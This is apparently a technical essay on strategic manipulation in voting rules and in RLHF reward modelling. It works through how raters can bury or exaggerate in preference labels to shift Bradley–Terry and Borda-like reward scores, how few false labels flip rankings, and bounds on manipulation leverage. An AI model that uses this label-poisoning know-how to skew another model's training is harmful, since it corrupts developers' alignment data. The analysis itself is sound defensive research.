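A rule counts as manipulable if one rater can gain by misreporting their ranking on just one profile. With three raters and four options, that means one of 24³ = 13,824 profiles. The theorem doesn't establish how many other profiles allow manipulation or how likely they are to arise.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also does not measure how much a rater gains by ranking strategically. A rater who gets a second choice instead of a nearly identical third choice counts the same as one who avoids a disaster. Nor does the theorem show whether anyone else is worse off, and in Lehtinen's simulations strategic voting often raised total utility.

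Grossi notes that the definition assumes the manipulator knows everyone else's ballot. He calls this generally unrealistic, though reasonable for small committees, and defends it as a worst-case assumption because a designer cannot predict what raters will know. The assumption makes a large difference. Under the Borda count with a fixed way of breaking ties, a rater who knows nothing about the other ballots has no reason to misreport if they will do so only when it gives a better result on at least one profile they consider possible and a worse result on none.

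Under Borda, a rater who does know them can easily find a ballot that gets a better result than an honest one. Singh and de Raaij give an example in which two raters prefer the options in the order b, a, c, d and a third prefers a, b, c, d. Honest ballots give b 8 points, a 7, c 3 and d 0. To make option a win, the third rater can put it first and then fill each place in turn with any option that would leave a the sole winner. Putting b second would give it 8 points, so the rater puts c there. Putting b third would tie it with a at 7, so d goes third and b goes last. Option a then wins by 7 points to 6. For Borda, plurality and many other rules that score the options, this method finds a ballot that makes the chosen option win whenever one exists.

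For some rules, including instant runoff, the same problem is computationally hard. Singh and de Raaij don't consider this much protection, because hardness concerns only the worst cases, and manipulation may be easy on almost every profile that occurs in practice.

### Ballots other than rankings

Asking for something other than rankings doesn't avoid the problem. In 1973, Gibbard derived the result on voting from a more general theorem about *game forms*. A game form specifies what each participant may do and which outcome follows, but not how much anyone values the outcomes. Participants could submit marks out of ten, lists of acceptable options, or comparisons between pairs of responses. The theorem covers game forms in which chance plays no role and at least three outcomes are possible. If every participant, whatever their preferences, has an action that is best regardless of what the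 others do, then one participant can force any outcome.

In approval voting, for example, each rater approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose ties go to the later letter in the alphabet, and a rater prefers a to b to c. If the other raters have given 5 approvals to a, 5 to b and 3 to c, this rater must approve a but not b, or b will win. If the others have given 3 to a, 5 to b and 5 to c, the rater must approve b but not c, or c will win. No single ballot is best in both cases. The rater doesn't have to report a false order to gain here, but still has to guess how the others will vote.

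The ranking theorem explains why other ballots don't help. Suppose every rater had a best action for each ranking they might hold. A designer could then ask for rankings and carry out those actions on the raters' behalf. The result would be a strategyproof ranking rule, so by the theorem it would have a dictator.

### Lotteries and ties

A language model usually samples its responses, so training produces a probability for each response rather than one winner. Gibbard's 1977 paper covers rules that turn raters' rankings into such probabilities. Raters must then compare lotteries over responses, and their ranking of the responses isn't enough to determine which lottery they prefer. Someone who prefers a to b and b to c may or may not prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c. Gibbard therefore calls a rule strategyproof only if no misreport raises a rater's expected utility, for any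 utilities that fit their true ranking.

Gibbard proves that every such rule is a *probability mixture* of unilateral and duple rules, meaning that it selects one of these rules at random with fixed probabilities. A *unilateral* rule ignores all ballots but one, and a *duple* rule restricts the result to a fixed pair of options. For example, one can draw a ballot at random and elect its first choice, draw two options at random and take a majority vote between them, or toss a coin to choose between these two procedures. He calls all three unattractive.

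Adding a Pareto requirement narrows the possibilities further. If there are at least three options and the rule gives zero probability to any option that everyone ranks below the same other option, the rule must be a mixture of dictatorial rules. If it must also never return a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one, it must have a single dictator. Gibbard extended the analysis to ballots other than rankings in 1978.

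Rules that can return several tied winners fall outside the original theorem. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether such a rule is manipulable without specifying how it breaks ties. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz instead compared sets of winners directly. They considered an optimist, who judges a set by its best member, and a pessimist, who judges it by its worst. If there are at least three options, each of which can be the sole winner, and neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by misreporting, then there is some rater whose first choice is always among the winners.

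Always having one's favourite among the winners is weaker than dictatorship, and it can be true of every rater at once. A rule that returns every option with at least one first place satisfies the theorem's conditions, and it always includes everyone's favourite. But ties must still be broken. Suppose this is done by lot, the other raters' first choices are a and c, and a rater values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0. An honest ballot leaves a and c tied, for an expected value of 0.5. Putting b first creates a three-way tie with an expected value of about 0.63.

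### Rules that return a whole ranking

The theorem does not apply directly to rules that return a group ranking, because a rater's ranking of the options doesn't determine how they would rank the possible group rankings. If raters care only about which option comes first, the theorem applies to the rule that picks that option. That assumption is reasonable when a developer trains a model towards the highest-scoring responses.

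If raters care about the rest of the group ranking, one has to specify how they compare group rankings. Walter Bossert and Ton Storcken (1992) assumed that raters prefer group rankings with a smaller Kemeny distance from their own, meaning fewer pairs of options ordered differently. Bossert and Yves Sprumont (2014) used a less demanding test, calling a rule strategyproof if no misreport changes the group ranking to another that lies between the honest result and the rater's own ranking. A ranking lies between two others if it keeps every comparison on which they agree.

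The Borda count fails even this test. In Singh and de Raaij's example, the honest scores rank the options b, a, c, d. When the third rater buries b, the group ranking becomes a, b, c, d, which is that rater's honest ranking. Any rater who most wants the group to adopt their own ranking would gain from this.

But some non-dictatorial rules pass it. The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots. Suppose the honest result is R, and R′ lies between R and rater i's own ranking, t pairs away from R. Then R′ is t pairs closer to i's ranking. Since R won on honest ballots, R′ must be at least t pairs further than R from the other ballots in total. A false ballot can favour R′ over R by at most t pairs, so R′ can at best tie with R, and only if they were already tied on honest ballots. If a fixed order breaks ties, R wins with either ballot. Strategyproofness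 is therefore possible here, but only because raters do not care solely about the top option. A rater who did could sometimes manipulate the Kemeny rule too.

### An impossibility theorem for RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues apply the theorem to training a model on raters' comparisons in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They call the raters labelers and write k for their number. Each rater has a reward function that is linear in known features of a response, and wants the trained model to score highly on it. A rater misreports by answering the comparisons as if they had a different reward function. The developer wants to maximise social welfare, defined as the average reward across raters.

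In this setting, a rater can gain by exaggerating even when there are only two responses. In one example, response a is worth ½ to each of two raters, and response b is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second. An existing method that maximises total reward chooses a, because a totals 1 and b totals ¾. If the first rater reports that a is worth nothing, a's total falls to ½ and the method chooses b, which that rater prefers. A majority vote between two options doesn't have this problem because strength of preference doesn't count.

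By their Theorem 3.5, any strategyproof RLHF algorithm with k raters has a worst-case loss of at least (k − 1)/k compared with the best policy. By Corollary 3.6, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is half with two raters and a tenth with ten.

The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem. There is one prompt, and each option becomes a response with its own feature. A rater's first choice gets a reward of 1, their second choice gets 1 − δ, and each later choice, in place j, gets δ(m − j), where δ is very small. These rewards preserve every ranking, so a strategyproof training algorithm gives a strategyproof voting rule. If the algorithm is deterministic, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the rule is dictatorial or has at most two attainable options.

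Suppose rater 1 is a dictator and ranks a₁ first and a₂ second, while everyone else ranks a₂ first and a₁ last. The algorithm must choose a₁, for a total reward of 1, although a₂ would give k − δ. As δ shrinks, the ratio approaches 1/k. If instead the algorithm can only ever choose between two of at least four options, every rater might rank those two at the bottom. The algorithm then gets almost no reward, although an option that everyone ranks first would give an average reward of 1.

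The result for random policies needs more options. It matters even for a deterministic algorithm, because Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters' answers contain random noise, so the policy learned from a finite set of comparisons can vary. For this case they use a profile in which each rater has a different favourite and all raters share the same second choice, which can be any of K options. A dictatorial rule never chooses the shared second choice. Each duple rule can choose between only two options, so for at least one of the K options, the duple rules' total chance of choosing it is at most 2/K. As δ shrinks, the loss is then at least (1 − 2/K)(1 − 1/k), where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, this bound is 0.81 when K is 20 and 0.891 when K is 200, and it approaches 0.9 as K grows.

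This part of the proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a strategyproof random rule is a mixture of dictatorial and duple rules, but Gibbard's theorem also allows unilateral rules that are not dictatorial. For example, a rule could draw a rater at random and toss a coin between that rater's top two options. This rule is strategyproof, and on the profile in the proof it chooses the shared second choice half the time, achieving more than half of the best possible welfare.

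A harder profile restores the bound on the ratio. In this profile, each rater has r − 1 favourites that nobody else values, every rater ranks the same shared option in place r, and all r rewards are close to 1. On average over all ways of relabelling the options, a strategyproof unilateral rule cannot give the shared option a better chance than any option ranked above it, because the rater whose ranking it uses would then gain by swapping the two. The shared option's chance is therefore at most 1/r. Its chance under duple rules also shrinks as the number of options grows. For large r, the policy almost always chooses something that at most one rater values, and welfare falls towards 1/k of its maximum.

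Kleine Buening and colleagues state in their published abstract that performing k times worse is a worst-case result. It depends on several unfavourable assumptions. The algorithm must be exactly strategyproof against every possible set of reports. Raters may rank the responses in any order, and their opinion of one response reveals nothing about their opinion of another. In the dictatorial case, everyone else must also share a favourite that the dictator likes almost as much as the dictator's own, and they must get almost nothing from the dictator's favourite. A dictatorship loses nothing when all raters have the same favourite. The loss of (k − 1)/k also depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward would double the loss but leave the ratio unchanged.

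## How reward models turn raters' comparisons into Borda scores

Raters who train a reward model usually see two responses at a time and pick the better one. The developer then combines all the comparisons into one score per response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that under idealised conditions these scores put the responses in the same order as the Borda count. So although a rater comparing A with B has no way to move C, the rater can still bury B by falsely labelling weaker responses as better than B in other comparisons.

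### What pooled labels contain

A *label* records which of two options a rater prefers. A rater who labels all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m options consistently has in effect submitted a full ranking. Developers usually pool the labels without identifying the raters, so the reward model learns only from p(a, b), the share of labels on a and b that favour a.

Since a Borda score is a total of pairwise wins, these shares are enough to compute it, but they don't determine how many raters rank an option first. Suppose two raters hold b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ a ≻ b. Every pair splits one to one, and b has one first place while a has none. If the raters hold a ≻ b ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a instead, every pair still splits one to one, but now a has one first place and b has none. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only scoring rule, up to rescaling, that a developer can compute from pairwise shares.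 A developer who has only pooled labels therefore cannot compute plurality, under which burying has no effect.

### From the loss to the Borda order

Write σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), so that the Bradley–Terry model gives a the chance σ(r(a) − r(b)) of beating b. The developer chooses the scores r that make the observed labels most likely, which means minimising a loss. For one pair the loss is

−p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

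The total loss averages this over all pairs and adds a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(a)², which keeps the scores from growing without limit.

The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). Raising r(a) slightly therefore changes the loss on the pair at the rate

−p(a, b)[1 − σ(r(a) − r(b))] + p(b, a) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)

because p(a, b) and p(b, a) add up to 1. The right-hand side is a's predicted win rate against b minus its observed win rate. At the minimum, the slopes for each option must cancel out, which gives the first-order condition (with a constant factor absorbed into λ):

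λr(a) + Σ_{c≠a} [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0

Without the penalty, this means a's predicted total wins over all its rivals equal its observed total. The predictions usually can't match the observed share for every pair, because there are only m scores to fit m(m − 1)/2 shares.

The Borda order follows in one more step. Count a comparison of a with itself as half a win, since σ(0) = ½, and define F(t) = λt + Σ_c σ(t − r(c)), where the sum now includes every option. The condition becomes

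F(r(a)) = ½ + Σ_{c≠a} p(a, c)

F is the same function for every option, and it always increases with t. One option therefore has a higher score than another exactly when its total on the right is higher, and so its average win rate and Borda score are higher too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this form without the penalty, and traces the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also repeats the theorem without the penalty.

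Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited labels, can give each option any score, and adds the penalty where the loss would otherwise have no minimum. It does not require the Bradley–Terry model to describe the raters correctly.

Even when raters label honestly, the Borda order can contradict both the majority's preference and average utility. In one of their examples, 60% of raters value x at 10, y at 3 and z at 2. Another 30% value them at 0, 3 and 2, and the last 10% at 0, 1 and 2. Option x has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for y, and wins 60% of its labels against each rival. But y wins 90% of its labels against z, so its average win rate is 65% and it gets the highest score. If there are 100 raters and 11 of the 60 who favour x falsely label y as worse than z, x gets the highest score instead, so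 the false labels would produce the result with the higher average utility.

### The 100-rater example as labels

In the 100-rater example, 52 raters hold the ranking B, A, C, D and 48 hold A, B, C, D. If all of them label all six pairs, the developer has 600 labels. Suppose three of A's supporters bury B by answering as if their ranking were A, C, D, B.

| Pair | Honest labels | Labels when three raters bury B |
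|---|---|---|
| A against B | 48–52 | 48–52 |
| A against C | 100–0 | 100–0 |
| A against D | 100–0 | 100–0 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 97–3 |
| B against D | 100–0 | 97–3 |
| C against D | 100–0 | 100–0 |

Each of the three flips two labels, so 6 of the 600 labels are false. B's total falls from 252 wins to 246 while A's stays at 248, so the reward model now scores A above B, even though every label comparing A with B is true. Five false labels would be enough, since B would then have 247 wins.

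With the six false labels, A's fitted score is about 0.04 higher than B's. The model therefore predicts that A beats B 50.9% of the time, although A wins only 48% of the actual labels comparing the two. B lost three comparisons to C and three to D. Because the model gives B a single score, fitting those losses lowers that score and so also lowers B's predicted win rate against A.

The theorem needs a penalty because some sets of labels, including the honest ones, have no finite scores that minimise the loss. In the honest labels, C and D never beat A or B, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two pairs widens. With a very small penalty, B's score is about 0.08 above A's, which reproduces B's 52% share.

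Gaps this small can matter once the developer trains the language model. In the idealised optimum that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β sets how far training may move the model from its starting point. At β = 50, training on the honest labels would raise the odds of B over A about 55-fold, whereas training with the six false labels would raise the odds of A over B more than sixfold.

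Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same connection to Borda. Stanford describes the increase in a response's probability as proportional to its Borda score. I think that is too strong, because the first-order condition implies only that a response with a higher Borda score gets a larger proportional increase.

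### Uneven sampling of pairs

Developers don't draw pairs uniformly from a fixed list. Halpern and colleagues allow both responses in a pair to be drawn independently from any single distribution. The scores then rank responses by their chance of beating a random draw from that distribution.

This changes how many raters must bury B for A to overtake it, and fewer are needed when more of the sampled responses are poor. Let w be the chance that a random draw is C or D. With honest labels, B's chance of beating a random draw exceeds A's by 0.02(1 − w), and each rater who buries B lowers B's chance by 0.01w. A therefore overtakes B when more than 2(1 − w)/w raters bury B. With uniform sampling, w is ½ and three raters are needed, as in the original example. One rater is enough if 80% of draws are C or D, but it takes 19 if only 10% are.

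The raters don't control that mix, because the responses come from a language model. Halpern and colleagues point out that these responses tend to be many paraphrases of a few answers. The number of paraphrases of each answer then affects the scores in much the same way as the nominated copies did in the Borda election.

Under uneven sampling, the penalty also shrinks the scores of rarely sampled responses more. It pulls every score towards zero with the same strength, but these responses have fewer labels to counteract it. A large enough penalty can make the order of the scores differ from the order of the win rates.

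Collecting extra labels on A against B makes burying harder. If the developer collects ten times as many labels on that pair as on any other, B's lead on it grows from 4 labels to 40. Each burier still takes only two wins from B, so A needs 21 buriers to finish ahead. Total wins still decide the order of A and B here because both face C and D equally often.

If A mostly meets weak rivals and B mostly meets strong ones, their average win rates no longer determine their order. The Bradley–Terry fit corrects for the strength of the opposition, as it does when ranking sports teams. If the model describes the raters correctly, it recovers the right scores whichever pairs the developer samples, provided the comparisons connect all the options. If the model describes the raters incorrectly, the scores depend on the choice of pairs. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025)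 reports that Noothigattu and colleagues used uneven pair counts to build a case in which the fitted scores contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

Stanford warns that different groups of raters may also label different pairs. Suppose that only A's 48 supporters label B against C and B against D, and that the loss gives every pair equal weight. If one of them buries B, B's share falls by 1/48 on each pair, or about 4.2 percentage points in total. B led A by 4 points, so a single rater reverses their order.

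### Raters who see few pairs

A rater who labels only one pair can still help bury B if that pair happens to contain B and a response that cannot win. The rater marks B as worse, and does not need to see the other responses to do so. If the developer assigns pairs at random and collects many labels, the shares come out as they would if every rater labelled every pair.

Actual data are much sparser than that. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that reward modelling typically compares each response with another only once. Ranking N items reliably takes on the order of N log N comparisons, far more than such data provide. Chance can then matter as much as strategy. If the developer drew 100 random labels comparing A with B, B's share in the sample would be 50% or less about 38% of the time, even though its true share is 52%.

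Xiao and colleagues analyse the case where every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label. Each share is then 0 or 1, and the fitted scores order the responses by how many pairs they win. This is the *Copeland rule*, which normally counts the majority contests each option wins. If one response beats all the others in the collected labels, the reward model ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice.

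The winner they guarantee is a winner among the labels, which may not be the group's Condorcet winner. In the 100-rater example, a randomly chosen rater has only a 52% chance of preferring B to A. Suppose that label goes to B. If the other raters are honest, B has three wins, A two, C one and D none. If the rater who compares B with C is burying B, then A, B and C tie at two wins each. If the rater who compares B with D is also burying B, B drops to one win while A and C keep two each. The scores still depend on B's results against third options, and a single false label now has a large effect on that prompt.

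Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model has the opposite effect. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. If all 100 raters had labeled each pair, B would have beaten both C and D by 97 votes to 3, and the three buriers would have changed nothing.

### Networks that generalise between prompts

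The theorem lets every option have its own score, but a reward model is a neural network that must also score responses to prompts it has never seen. Labels on one prompt therefore affect scores on others. If the network treats many prompts as similar, single labels on each of them act like repeated labels on one pair, and the shares are again proportions of raters. I then expect the fit to behave more like Borda than like Copeland, even though no pair has more than one label.

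Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the Borda prediction on a simple artificial problem. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is twice the number for half the raters and zero for the other half. Average utility still equals the number, so the options above 0.8 have the highest average utility. But half the raters put them last, so their Borda scores only match those of options between about 0.35 and 0.45. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores.

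Siththaranjan and colleagues found a limit to this pooling when they trained language-model reward models on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The two halves contained very different prompts, and the reward models learned to distinguish them, scoring answers to harmful prompts on harmlessness and answers to other prompts on helpfulness. To make the two standards conflict, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. The Borda result therefore applies to disagreement that nothing in the network's input predicts. If A's supporters labelled only prompts of a recognisable kind, their false labels might have little effect on the scores for other prompts.

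After the relabelling, a model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response on 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on helpfulness labels did so on 52% of the prompts, and one trained only on harmlessness labels did so on 4%. The 25% result is consistent with Borda pooling, but many other ways of averaging the two standards would also give a figure between 4% and 52%. To check for such hidden disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of scores for each response.

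A network that is too inflexible can fail to reproduce the Borda order. Xiao and colleagues report a result by Ge and colleagues that a reward function linear in its parameters can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences, and can score a response below one that every rater likes less, even when every pair has the same number of labels. A linear reward function also spreads the effects of burying, because a rater who marks B down lowers the weight on B's features, which lowers the score of every response that shares them.

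### Ranking several responses at once

Some developers ask raters for rankings instead of single comparisons. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its procedure, in which a rater ranks four to nine responses to a prompt. OpenAI then turns each ranking into one label for every pair of responses, or 6 to 36 labels. The rater has submitted a complete ballot on those responses, so burying works as it does in a Borda election.

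A developer can also fit the rankings directly with the *Plackett–Luce model*. This treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a from the remaining set S is

e^(r(a)) / Σ_{c∈S} e^(r(c))

For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. *Rank Centrality* (2012) notes that the Plackett–Luce model also implies Bradley–Terry probabilities for every pair within a longer ranking. If raters' rankings followed the model, both methods would recover the same scores from enough data.

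When raters disagree in ways that the model cannot describe, the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce fits can give different orders. In the 100-rater example, two buriers leave A and B tied at 248 wins under Bradley–Terry but put A narrowly ahead under Plackett–Luce. Asking for full rankings and fitting them directly would therefore make B slightly easier to bury in this case.

### Exaggerating instead of burying

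Burying changes the order of a rater's options. If a developer also estimates how strongly raters feel, raters can gain by exaggerating the strength of their preferences. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine fit a separate reward function for each rater, a weighted sum of a response's features, and then combine the functions. The consistency of a rater's labels indicates how strong a preference is, because under the Bradley–Terry model a rater with a mild preference will often pick the response they like less.

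Their Proposition 3.3 rests on the earlier example in which one of two raters pretends to dislike response a. Response a has the features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0). Rater 1 weights the two features (1, 0) and rater 2 weights them (0, 1). Rater 1 doesn't care about the second feature but reports weights of (1, −1), as if it were a defect. This cancels rater 2's positive weight on it, so the method that maximises total reward chooses b instead of a.

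The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. Suppose rater 2's weights are (½, ½). If both raters report honestly, a gives each rater a reward of ½, while b gives rater 2 only ⅜, so the method chooses a. If rater 1 instead reports (1, −1), a appears to give that rater a reward of 0, and the method chooses b.

Rater 1 prefers b to a and never has to reverse that preference. Honest answers would favour b in 56% of comparisons between the two, and answers based on the false weights would favour it in 68%. Pooling the labels doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Rater 2 picks a in 62% of comparisons, so with equal numbers of labels from each rater, a wins 53% of the pooled labels if rater 1 is honest and 47% if rater 1 exaggerates. Majority voting between two options is no longer strategyproof when honest raters answer inconsistently and a strategic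 rater can answer more consistently.

Proposition 3.4 concerns how much damage one rater can do to the method that maximises total reward. Suppose eleven raters judge responses on three features, and the method accepts any weight vector with a length of at most 10. Ten raters put a weight of 1 on the first feature, the eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second, and none puts any weight on the third. Response a scores 0.9999 on the first feature and zero on the others. Response b scores zero on the first, 0.01 on the second and 0.99995 on the third.

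If everyone is honest, the method chooses a, for a total reward of 9.999. If the eleventh rater instead reports a weight of 10 on the third feature and none on the others, response b appears to be worth 9.9995, and the method chooses it. Its true total reward is 0.01, all of which goes to the eleventh rater. Making b's score on the second feature smaller brings the loss arbitrarily close to the total reward the group could have had.

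In this construction, the eleventh rater gains almost nothing by destroying nearly all of the group's welfare. The construction also requires that rater to claim ten times the intensity of anyone else. If the other ten also had weights of length 10, a would be worth almost 100 and the eleventh rater could not override them. Pooling labels also limits exaggeration, because a rater can at most pick their preferred option in every label they give. If the eleven raters label a against b equally often, a wins 71% of the pooled labels when all are honest and 66% when the eleventh always picks b.

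### Luce's independence condition and Arrow's

Writers on choice models often say that the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models satisfy "independence of irrelevant alternatives". They mean a condition due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which is different from Arrow's. Luce's choice axiom is one of the many routes to the Bradley–Terry model that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, bring together. It requires the odds of choosing a over b to be the same whatever else is on offer:

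P(a from S) / P(b from S) = P(a from {a, b}) / P(b from {a, b})

for every set S that contains both. The fitted scores always satisfy this, because both sides equal e^(r(a) − r(b)).

Luce's condition compares different sets of options while the scores stay the same, whereas Arrow's compares different profiles, from which the developer would learn different scores. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore satisfy Luce's condition exactly and still let raters bury B.

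With the six false labels in the 100-rater example, the fitted odds of A over B are about 1.04 to 1. These odds are the same whether the choice is between A and B alone or among all four options, as Luce's condition requires. If the three buriers label honestly instead, the odds fall to about 0.92 to 1 even though no label comparing A with B has changed, which violates Arrow's condition. Removing C and D from the options after training leaves A ahead of B, but removing them from the training data and refitting the scores puts B ahead.

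## How much one rater or a group can gain by misreporting

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting under nearly all rules. Rules differ in how much a false ballot achieves, how often one helps the rater, and how hard a helpful one is to find. When raters far outnumber options, a false ballot achieves less under the Borda count than under most rules, but raters more often have a chance to gain from one.

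### Weighing a lie in honest ballots

A rater who dislikes the likely result can misreport, or can recruit people with the same ranking to submit it honestly. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) compare these options in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* They define a rule's *manipulation leverage* as the number of extra truthful copies of a rater's ballot needed, in the worst case, to match that rater's best misreport.

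Let P be the honest profile, and let P + k≻ᵢ be P with k more copies of rater i's honest ranking. The leverage of a rule f with n raters is the smallest k such that, for every k′ ≥ k, every P, every rater i and every false ballot ≻′ᵢ, rater i does not rank f(≻′ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) above f(P + k′≻ᵢ). A rule with zero leverage is strategyproof. The definition doesn't depend on how strong raters' preferences are or on which profiles are likely.

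Berker and colleagues illustrate it with four options. With 101 raters, their example is as follows.

| Raters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the manipulator) | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |
| 25 | b, c, d, a |
| 25 | c, d, a, b |
| 49 | d, c, b, a |

If the manipulator reports honestly, the Borda scores are 30 for a, 127 for b, 224 for c and 225 for d, so d, the manipulator's last choice, wins. If the manipulator instead reports c, a, b, d, then c gains two points and wins by 226 to 225. Achieving the same result honestly would take two extra copies of the manipulator's true ballot, because each copy gives c one point and d none. One extra copy would produce a tie.

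Under instant runoff, d also wins on honest ballots, and the same false ballot elects c: a and b go out first, b's 25 supporters move to c, and c beats d by 51 to 50. Adding copies of the manipulator's honest ballot, however, strengthens a, which nearly everyone else ranks low. With fewer than 24 copies, a still goes out first and d still wins. With more, b and c tie for elimination, and if the tie-break removes c, d keeps winning until the manipulator has 100 copies and a has a majority.

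The definition requires the result to hold for every k′ ≥ k because extra honest ballots can hurt the rater who adds them. Berker and colleagues give an instant-runoff profile with 27 raters and five options in which one rater can get their third choice by lying. With 2 to 6 copies of that rater's honest ballot, their second choice wins. With 8 to 18 copies, their last choice wins, and their favourite wins outright only with 20 or more.

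### The leverage of common rules

| Rule | Leverage | With 4 options and 101 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 50 |
| Minimax | About n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | 67 to 69 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 100 |
| Black's rule (the Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none) | n − 1 | 100 |
| Antiplurality (the option with the fewest last places) | Unlimited | Unlimited |

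Under plurality, suppose 50 raters put b first, 50 put c first, and the last rater prefers a to b and b to c. If ties go to c, then c wins when this rater is honest, but the rater can elect b by putting it first. Adding honest copies of this rater only adds first places for a, which needs 51 to win, so it takes 50 copies to change the result. Under antiplurality, the option with the fewest last places wins. Suppose every rater ranks a first and b second, and ties go to b. One rater can elect a by putting b last, but no number of honest copies can do so, because they never put b last.

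The bound for Borda follows from comparing two options. Suppose a rater prefers x to y, and a lie elects x, but y wins if the rater instead votes honestly and adds k copies of the honest ballot. The honest ballot puts x at least 1 point ahead of y, and no ballot can put it more than m − 1 points ahead, so the lie gained x at most m − 2 points against y. Since x was level with y or ahead after the lie, it was at most m − 2 points behind with the rater's honest ballot. Each added copy recovers at least one point, so with k ≥ m − 2 copies, y can at most be level with x. In that case they were also level after the lie, when the tie-break favoured x, so y cannot win. The bound doesn't depend on the number of raters. It is tight because a burier can gain m − 2 points while an honest copy gains only one.

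Condorcet methods cannot match this. Berker and colleagues show that when n is odd, any rule that treats raters alike and follows majorities has leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. The majority condition need only hold when raters submit just two different rankings, in which case the rule must elect the top option of the more common one. In the circular profile with 50 raters on each of its three rankings, one group gets neither its first nor its second choice, whatever the rule elects. If that group had only one rater, the rater could instead submit the ranking of the group whose favourite is the rater's second choice. That ranking would then have 51 of the 101 ballots, so the rater's second choice would win. Adding 49 copies of the rater's honest ballot would instead restore the circular profile, with its worse result for the rater.

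### Can any rule do better than Borda?

Berker and colleagues prove that if a rule treats all raters alike, lets every option win on some profile, and has leverage of at most K for every number of raters, then K is at least m − 2, so no such rule can improve on Borda's leverage. The first two conditions both matter. For example, a rule that discards all but three fixed options and applies Borda to those has leverage 1, but it fails the second condition because the discarded options can never win.

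In outline, the proof extends the rule to fractional numbers of ballots and finds a profile at which tiny changes can make any of the m options win. Near that profile, every ranking has a weight in the contest between two options, and the leverage bound limits a false ranking's weight to at most K + 1 times an honest one's. If the options are arranged in a circle, the ranking c₁, c₂, …, cₘ supports an option against the next one m − 1 times and opposes cₘ against c₁ once. The weights around the circle must cancel, so the one opposing comparison must weigh as much as the other m − 1 together, which requires K + 1 ≥ m − 1. Borda's points balance in the same way, with one point between neighbours on a ballot and m − 1 between its two ends. Berker and colleagues found the proof through repeated interactions with GPT-6.1 Sol, an AI model, and then rewrote it. It is much longer than their other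 proofs, so I want independent specialists to check it.

A bound that doesn't depend on n also helps when every rater has the same choice to make. Suppose each rater may submit either one false ballot or an honest ballot with k extra copies. Under Borda with k = m − 2, honesty is at least as good as lying whatever the others do. Under a rule that follows majorities, no k is large enough. If three raters hold the three circular rankings and all are honest, one of them gets their third choice or worse. If that rater instead submits one false ballot identical to the ranking with their second choice on top, their second choice gets a majority of k + 2 to k + 1. A designer couldn't run such a scheme, because nobody can tell which ballots are honest, but raters face a similar choice whenever they can spend effort recruiting people instead of working out a lie.

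### Groups of raters

To extend leverage to groups, Berker and colleagues copy each member of the group k times and ask whether every member would still have preferred the lie. They warn that their results do not carry over to groups in general, and show that a group's leverage can be infinite. In their example, which uses Copeland's rule with at least five options and an odd number of raters, 13 or more, option c₁ wins on honest ballots. One member of a pair ranks c₃, c₂, c₁, c₄, c₅ and the other ranks c₅, c₄, c₂, c₁, c₃. They agree only that c₂ is better than c₁, and c₂ already beats c₁ head to head. Equal numbers of honest copies cancel out in every other contest, so no number of them changes the winner. But if both members put c₂ first, it beats every other option and wins.

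Borda's bound does carry over to groups. If c raters lie together and elect x, their lie improves x's margin over any y that they all like less than x by at most c(m − 2) points. Adding one honest copy of each member improves that margin by at least c points, so m − 2 copies of each are still enough to match the lie's gain, even if the members' rankings differ.

### How many options does a reward model have?

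The leverage of m − 2 is less reassuring when m is large. When OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, it ranged from 2 to 7. With nine responses, five out of 100 raters who bury B help A against B as much as 40 supporters who honestly rank A just above B.

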